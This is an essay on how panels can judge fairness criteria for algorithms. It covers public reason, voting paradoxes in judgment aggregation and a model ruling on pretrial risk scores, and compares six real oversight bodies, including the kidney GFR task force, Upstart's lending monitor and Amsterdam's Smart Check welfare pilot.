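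Badano would replace relevance with "full acceptability", the source of Wong's proposed rule for protecting minorities. Decision-makers would have to seek reasons that every reasonable person could accept. A reasonable person is someone who is likewise committed to finding decisions that everyone with that commitment can accept. This does define whom the panel has to satisfy, though by their attitude rather than their opinions. But, as Wong accepts, full acceptability cannot settle a conflict between two strong claims.

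Wong warns that either version of the condition may exclude people who do not express themselves in formal arguments. A panel could reduce this risk by letting someone who was needlessly jailed describe what happened, without expecting them to defend a criterion.

Binns (2017) considers a similar problem in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. Suppose a bank has to justify its credit-scoring system to an applicant it has rejected. The exercise is a formality if the bank judges the justification by its own standards, but if applicants judge it by theirs, any of them could block even an accurate and responsible system. Binns draws on public reason, the idea in political philosophy that people should justify shared rules by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept, despite their different beliefs.

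Public reason limits the arguments available to both the operators of a system and the people it affects. A bank may fail to justify a score if it can say only that a neural network produced it. But a tenant who used to get preferential treatment because of their religion has no valid complaint when a landlord's new system stops favouring them. One objection is that democratic laws already impose these limits. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that having to justify a system forces its operator to spell out the system's goals and constraints.

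Public reason is better at excluding bad reasons than at choosing between good ones. One panel member may want equal error rates to protect innocent defendants, while another wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone. People of any religion or party could accept both reasons. If the members still disagree after discussion, the panel will probably have to vote.

### How voting can fail

Suppose the three members of a panel agree that the county should require equal error rates if, and only if, two things are true: rearrest is a valid outcome label, and wrong predictions are the harm that matters most. They vote as follows:

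| | Is the label valid? | Are error rates the harm that matters? | Require equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the panel is not. It accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Two of these scholars, Kornhauser and Sager, admitted they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" (quoted in Grossi and Pigozzi, *Judgment Aggregation*, 2012).

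A cleverer voting rule would not solve it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure for combining judgments on connected questions like these can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of consistent individual views
- give every member equal weight
- treat every question in the same way
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers

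Voting directly on the criteria can fail too. Suppose the members of another panel rank three criteria:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Equal error rates | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |
| Member 2 | Predictive parity | Demographic parity | Equal error rates |
| Member 3 | Demographic parity | Equal error rates | Predictive parity |

Two of the three members prefer equal error rates to predictive parity, two prefer predictive parity to demographic parity, and two prefer demographic parity to equal error rates. Whichever criterion the panel chooses, a majority would prefer another. If the panel votes on two criteria and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so the chair can decide the result by choosing the order. In a follow-up paper, List and Pettit (2004) compare inconsistent judgments with established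 results about combining preferences.

If every combination of views is equally likely, a three-member panel will contradict itself on two premises and a conclusion 9% of the time, and its rankings of three criteria will form a cycle 6% of the time. In large groups, these figures approach 25% and 9%, according to List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. Real members' views are not random, so the figures do not predict how often an actual panel would face either problem.

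### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow. In the example, the panel would then require equal error rates, although two of its three members oppose this. The ruling would at least be consistent and come with reasons.

Voting on premises can also make a panel more accurate. In an example from List, each member has a 65% chance of being right about each of two premises, and so only a 42% chance of accepting both when both are true. In that case, a three-member panel would reach the correct conclusion 52% of the time by voting on the premises, but only 38% of the time by voting on the conclusion. But if only one premise is true, the panel would accept a false conclusion 20% of the time by voting on the premises, compared with 13% by voting on the conclusion. A panel that worries more about imposing an unjustified requirement might therefore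 prefer to vote on the conclusion. This analysis applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether a label is valid is partly a factual question, but there is no agreed way to check whether error rates are the harm that matters most.

Members can also vote against what they believe. Member 2 thinks the label is valid but could block equal error rates by voting that it isn't. List points out that if every member votes only to get the outcome they want, voting on the premises gives the same result as voting on the conclusion.

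Voting only on reasons works badly when members agree on a conclusion for different reasons. Suppose all three members want to reject a tool, one because of its label, one because of its error rates, and one because the county should not jail people for predicted crimes. Each reason loses by two votes to one, so the panel would approve a tool that every member opposes. It is safer to vote on both the reasons and the conclusion, and to resume discussion if they conflict. List and Pettit note that discussion may bring views close enough together for majority voting to work, but this is not guaranteed.

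A default determines what happens if the panel can't reach a decision. Requiring a large enough majority prevents contradictions but may leave questions open. With three connected questions, the majority must exceed two-thirds, according to List and Pettit's result, so a three-member panel must be unanimous. The panel in the example would then decide nothing. A default also ends a cycle if replacing it takes a unanimous vote. But deadlock benefits the vendor if the county keeps using the tool until the panel agrees, and the tool's opponents if the county suspends it. Officials who answer to the public should therefore set the default before anyone knows how the members will vote.

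Requiring written reasons makes a contradiction hard to miss, though it does not remove it. Whoever drafted the first panel's ruling would have to explain why the panel accepted both premises but rejected equal error rates. Insincere voting also becomes riskier, because Member 2 would have to defend a claim about the label that they do not believe. Wong considers the exchange of reasons essential to legitimacy. He criticizes a project that let a crowd vote on which features an algorithm could fairly use, because the participants did not have to answer one another.

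Recording dissent helps anyone who reviews the decision, though it does not change the result. If new research showed that arrests were a poor measure of crime, reviewers could use Member 3's dissent to find the part of the ruling to reconsider.

### A model ruling

In the two-group example, 80% of the tool's flags are right in each group, but the false positive rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Suppose the county detains everyone the tool flags. The panel has to decide whether to equalize the false positive rates.

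Raising group B's rate would help nobody. Lowering group A's rate to 5% would spare 75 people needless detention but miss 300 more true cases, or four for each person spared. Lowering it is worthwhile only if a needless detention is more than four times as bad as a missed case.

But the same trade-off exists in group B, where four out of five flags are also correct. If everyone the tool flags has about an 80% risk, a panel that favours releasing flagged people in group A should also favour releasing them in group B, unless detention does more harm in group A. A member who thinks fairness requires equal error rates would reject this reasoning.

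One possible ruling, with invented details, is:

1. Purpose: The county board decided to use risk scores in pretrial detention, and answers to voters for that decision. The panel has reviewed only how the county uses them.
2. Prediction target: A true case is a defendant whom police arrest for a new violent offence within two years. The panel excluded minor offences because arrests for them depend too much on where police patrol.
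3. Groups: The auditor must compare groups A and B, and men and women within each.
4. Comparability: Defendants with similar charges and criminal records are comparable. Income and neighbourhood do not justify different treatment.
5. Criterion: A flag must be equally reliable in each group, and the same cut-off must apply to everyone. Before seeing results by group, the panel judged a needless detention to be three times as bad as a missed case, so the county may detain people only if their risk is above 75%.
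6. Tolerance: The share of flags that are right may differ between groups A and B by up to ten points, since chance alone could produce a gap of nearly seven. For the smaller groups, the auditor must also report the margin of error.
7. Measurement: An independent auditor must test the tool on local defendants whom judges released before the county adopted it, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.
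8. Verdict: The tool meets the standard by two votes to one. The majority accepts that innocent people in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The dissenting member believes that innocent people should face the same risk of detention whatever their group.
9. Appeal: A flagged defendant may ask a judge to overrule the tool. Any resident may ask the panel to reconsider this ruling, and the panel will review it after a year.

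The result depends heavily on the panel's judgment, in the fifth part, that a needless detention is three times as bad as a missed case. If the panel had said five times, the cut-off would have been 83%, and the county could not have detained people with an 80% risk in either group. Stevenson and Mayson's survey asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime, and their answers imply a cut-off much higher than 75%. A resident could cite that survey in an appeal without disputing any of the auditor's figures.

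## What happened when outside panels judged real systems?

The invented panel in that model ruling could settle nearly every part of the question, but real panels usually have a narrower job and less power. Six have left enough of a record to compare: a medical task force, a monitor of an online lender, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, two corporate boards and a university review panel.

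### The kidney task force

Doctors assess kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories usually estimate it from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. For about two decades, US formulas also used race, because Black people have higher creatinine levels on average. The formulas gave a Black patient a higher GFR, a sign of healthier kidneys, than a white patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level.

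This difference could delay a transplant. US patients with advanced kidney disease can start building up waiting time once their GFR falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Suppose a formula adds 15% for Black patients. A white patient whose results give a GFR of 18 qualifies, but a Black patient with the same results gets 20.7 and does not. Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether the Black patient's kidneys really work better, which may not be true even if the adjustment is right on average.

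In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology formed a task force on the issue, after medical students and trainees led calls for change. Its members included kidney doctors, pharmacists, geneticists, biostatisticians and laboratory specialists, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. Hundreds of patients, relatives, clinicians and others also gave their views.

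Before the final report, the National Kidney Foundation published an update, *Reassessing Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, that described the task force's charge as finding a race-free approach. The members therefore did not have to agree on whether race belonged in the formula, only on the more technical question of what to use instead.

The task force worked for ten months and identified 26 ways to estimate GFR. Twelve did not use race, but researchers had developed seven of those twelve without any Black participants, as Titus reports in *CAP Today*, a magazine for pathologists. The task force chose five approaches developed in diverse populations for closer study. It checked their accuracy against directly measured GFR, and also considered whether every laboratory could run the test, how a change would affect care and research, and what patients needed. It narrowed the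 list by consensus instead of voting.

In *National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology Release New Way* (2021), the two societies announced that the task force had recommended a new version of the standard creatinine formula, refitted without race. The task force also wanted doctors to use cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, more often to confirm the estimate.

Removing race from the creatinine formula changed which patients its errors affect. The new formula tends to underestimate GFR in Black people and slightly overestimate it in everyone else, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of the test's use in patients with diabetes. The old formula was more accurate for people who are not Black. An underestimate can get a sick patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead doctors to diagnose kidney disease in a healthy person, while an overestimate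 can cause them to miss the disease.

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects to the change for this reason. He cites a projection that 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults would lose their chronic kidney disease diagnosis under the new formula. He also argues that under the old formula, Black and non-Black patients with the same measured kidney function received the same treatment. This is close to an argument for calibration within groups. The new formula meets a different standard, under which people of the same age and sex with the same blood result get the same estimate.

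The second blood test, for cystatin C, may ease this conflict. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled studies of formulas that combine cystatin C with creatinine. The average error was 1.8 units for both Black and non-Black participants, although the figure for Black participants was much less certain. Even with both tests, the version without race had a smaller error for Black participants but overestimated GFR in the others.

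The task force's report, published as *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022), urged adoption of its formula across the United States, but the task force could not require it. The national transplant network could set rules for transplant programmes, and in June 2022 it required them to use race-neutral estimates for all new patients on the waiting list. This did not help Black patients already on the list, so a further rule required hospitals to adjust those patients' waiting times.

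*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up the 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for an adjustment:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained 2.7 years on average under the new rule, and half gained 1.7 years or less. Nearly as many other patients the rule was meant to help gained nothing, because it relied on old test results and nobody could find one old enough for them.

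### The Upstart monitor

Upstart's lending platform uses machine learning to approve and price loans. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that the company's use of education data could penalize people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have a neutral monitor test the model. They chose Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, which worked with two other firms.

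The monitor published four reports. The last, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes unusually good access to Upstart's model and data. Both sides had to work around confidentiality, which made the tests slower than Upstart's own tests would have been.

The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was acting as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. It did find that the model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate. The parties said in their joint announcement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), that the monitor had found no pricing disparities. Black, Hispanic and female applicants did face some higher interest rates, but the gaps were too small to count as disparities under the monitor's thresholds.

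Upstart changed a good deal. Before testing began, it had already switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It adjusted the income figures so that colleges where one racial group makes up at least 80% of students were equal to the others on average. During the monitorship, it improved its tests for proxies and agreed to a stricter standard than the four-fifths rule. It would look for a less discriminatory model whenever a group's impact ratio was below 0.9 and the gap was statistically significant. However, it planned to use its newest search method mainly when the ratio fell below 0.8, because of the cost.

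The two sides could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should give up for a smaller disparity. Under disparate impact law, the question is whether a less discriminatory model would still meet the lender's legitimate business needs.

In an invented example of the disagreement, Upstart's current model has an accuracy score of 0.80 and will probably score between 0.78 and 0.82 in use. A second model scores 0.79 and would approve more Black applicants. The monitor would treat the second model as good enough because its score falls within that range. Upstart would compare the two models directly and reject the second if tests on the same applicants showed that it was almost certainly worse by 0.005 to 0.015.

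Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model is less accurate than another, since two models can have overlapping ranges even when one is reliably worse. But a reliable difference can be too small to matter to the business, and whether it matters is closer to the legal question. The monitor's range is not an ideal test of that either, because a lender with more data would have a narrower range and could reject more alternatives, even if their lower accuracy cost it no more money.

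Relman Colfax also estimated the business effects of an alternative model. It was almost as good at predicting defaults as Upstart's model and would probably have benefited Upstart directly. But it could have affected the lenders and investors who supply the money, and Upstart said they were highly sensitive to accuracy. Other lenders set a fixed limit on how much performance they will give up for a smaller disparity. For example, a lender that tolerates a 5% drop before rebuilding an ageing model may accept the same drop to reduce a disparity.

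The monitor warned that a company will rarely adopt a fairer model if it insists that the model be as accurate as the existing one, which developers have already tuned for accuracy. Elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". The monitor also accepted that a court might side with Upstart. No court had to decide, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 with both positions on record.

The monitor found an alternative model that it thought would probably have been viable, but Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor therefore recommended a method for future versions instead of a specific replacement. Upstart says its own approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this, so it is unclear whether more Black applicants got loans as a result.

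### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. An investigator can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. City officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more applications with errors.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender and nationality. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, which could carry over caseworkers' biases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, gives the results of the first version by nationality:

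| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

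This criterion resembles equal false positive rates, but it gives less protection to honest applicants from a group with a higher base rate. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group would meet the city's standard, but it would flag 37% of the non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, compared with 28% of the Dutch ones.

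The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the welfare AI project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others, did not approve it.

City staff presented the model, including its data and bias analysis, to the Council in late 2021. In March 2022, the Council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the Council objected that some variables, such as year of birth, were discriminatory, and that the city used algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. The Council also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

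The developers removed age and some other variables, but no change to the model could resolve the objection that the city should not score applicants at all. The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, thought the Council would never have approved because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. They had some reason to fear one, since false fraud accusations had brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

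The developers then tested the first version on real applications, with no consequences for the applicants. This version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers also tested the caseworkers, which few organizations do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

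To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. For the other applications, they did the reverse. Almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants were then wrongly flagged. But the gap between the two groups in how often a flag was wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

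Before the pilot, the city claimed in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at choosing whom to investigate. In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

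The reversal may be partly due to chance. Caseworkers had flagged about 7% of people. If the model flagged twice that share, and half of those flags were wrong, it would have wrongly flagged about 110 people. If equal numbers of women and men had applied, a split of 61 women and 50 men would produce a 22% gap, and a difference of 11 people could easily arise by chance. The city called its bias analysis inconclusive.

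Accounts of the model's accuracy also differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased investigations and that the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding problem applications. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city's evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives.

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on the project, recommended that it stop using Smart Check. He had warned that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against groups such as migrant women. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Its members had learned of the pilot only in the month it was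 due to start.

The Participation Council got the result it wanted about 20 months after asking for it, but its advice was probably not the deciding factor. The city acted only when its own tests failed to show that the model was fair. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its analysis had found them biased too. One of the model's developers described this to the Pulitzer Center as "a bit like no decision". The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

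### Google's council and Axon's board

Companies have also set up their own outside panels. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an advisory council that would consider issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) listed eight members, including a behavioural economist, a mathematician, a philosopher, a former diplomat and the founder of a drone company. Google planned four meetings that year, starting in April.

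The dispute was over who should sit on the council. Time reported that hundreds of Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on gay and transgender people. Another person declined to serve. Google ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it.

Google had some reason to include members with different politics, since a panel of people who agree may overlook objections that much of the public shares. But Google chose the members itself and had no accepted way to answer people who thought a member would not treat them as equals. The council never judged a system, so its failure is evidence only about how panel members are appointed.

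Axon, which makes Tasers, had an AI ethics board for several years. The board was only advisory, but members credited it with Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products, withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, and support legislation on licence plate readers (Policing Project, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, 2022).

In spring 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of Taser-armed drones for situations in which police might otherwise use a gun, but it worked out what controls Axon would need if it went ahead anyway. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to place such drones in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back, and its own rules required it to consult them first, according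 to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6. Only eight had voted against the small trial, so at least one of the nine must have supported it. The members had disagreed about cautious use of the drones, but most objected to Axon ignoring the process and to the surveillance, which they thought would harm communities of colour. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that the drones could save lives and that the public needed to discuss the idea, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

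Axon halted the plan. The resignations seem to have had more effect than the vote, but members can resign only once, and those who leave can no longer see what the company is planning. The Markup reported the following year that Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

### Stanford's control over research money

Researchers have a stronger reason to pay attention to Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, because since 2020 those who want certain AI grants at the university have had to complete it before they receive any money. They describe the risks their project poses to society and to particular groups, and explain how they will reduce them. At least two members of a faculty panel then respond. Its members come from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology.

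*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) covers the first 41 proposals. The panel sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small ones for further work. If a disagreement continued, the panel could recommend against funding, but the institute that awarded the grants made the final decision. The panel eventually supported every project.

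In one case, researchers wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that such a system might learn to focus on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out, who often come from poorer families. The problem was with the target, as it was in the health-care algorithm that predicted cost, but the panel caught it before anyone built the system. The researchers agreed to work with experts on educational equity and test the tutors with diverse groups.

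In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised risks that researchers had missed. Its most common concern was harm to particular groups, which it raised for 11 projects and researchers had mentioned in only 7.

In a survey of researchers from 23 of the small projects, 58% agreed that the review had influenced their design. Among those whose projects the panel had sent back, the figure was 67%, but that was only four people out of six. The effect looked smaller in interviews, where four of 16 researchers could name a specific change they had made. Two of those changes were significant. Another six researchers expected the review to affect their work later.

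All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those who didn't have to revise their proposals would repeat it only if it were compulsory, so a voluntary process would probably have missed some of them.

These figures have limits, most of which Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. They did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the review. The people who created the review also wrote the evaluation, although others conducted the interviews. A change in a research plan does not show that the resulting system treated people more fairly. The panel also included no members of the communities the research might affect.

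The review has continued. In a submission to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, said the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals for research worth over $67 million. Bias was the most common risk, appearing in 80% of the institute's projects.

### Which features went with influence?

The six panels differed in several ways that could explain how much influence they had:

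| Panel | Who set it up | What it could examine | Who had the last word | How disagreement ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney task force | Two medical organizations | Formulas and evidence of their accuracy | Laboratories and the transplant network | Consensus |
| Upstart monitor | Upstart and two advocacy groups | The model and its data | Upstart | Both positions published |
| Participation Council | City of Amsterdam | City staff's account of the model | City officials and the city council | The city overrode the advice, then stopped the pilot |
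| Google's council | Google | Nothing before it closed | Google | Google dissolved it |
| Axon's board | Axon | Products in development | Axon | A vote, then resignations |
| Stanford review | Stanford faculty and institutes | Research proposals | The funder | More rounds of feedback |

None of the panels could impose a decision. The clearest changes came when an organization that could impose one acted on the panel's advice, as the transplant network did, or withheld funding until the panel had finished, as Stanford's funder did. Upstart and Axon could refuse advice with few immediate consequences. Upstart adopted nearly everything its monitor recommended except the standard that might have required it to use a less accurate model. Still, companies sometimes accept real limits on advice alone, as Axon did when it went without facial recognition.

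Good access did not guarantee influence. The Upstart monitor could examine a working model for three years but failed to get its main recommendation adopted. Still, access made the disagreement specific enough for a regulator or court to take up. The Participation Council, which relied on presentations by city staff, could object to the system's purpose and choice of variables, but it could not have produced the error rates that eventually worried the city.

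The timing of reviews also mattered. Stanford's panel reviewed plans that researchers could still easily change, though one researcher said its advice on data collection came too late. Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished assessing it. The Participation Council advised the city more than a year before the pilot, but this early advice was not enough because nobody had to act on it.

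These comparisons are weak evidence about what caused the outcomes. The kidney task force differed from Google's council in its subject, members, sponsor and powers, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The task force's sponsors had also asked for a formula without race, and might have adopted one without a panel. In Amsterdam, a national scandal had already made officials afraid of discrimination. Panels that left public reports are also probably more successful than those that companies ignored in private.

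Six cases are enough to show that advisory panels are not always powerless, and that neither expert members nor full access to a model ensures that anyone follows their advice. The cases provide less evidence about whether panels make systems fairer. The kidney formula, for example, helped some Black patients get credit for years of waiting but made estimates less accurate for people who are not Black.
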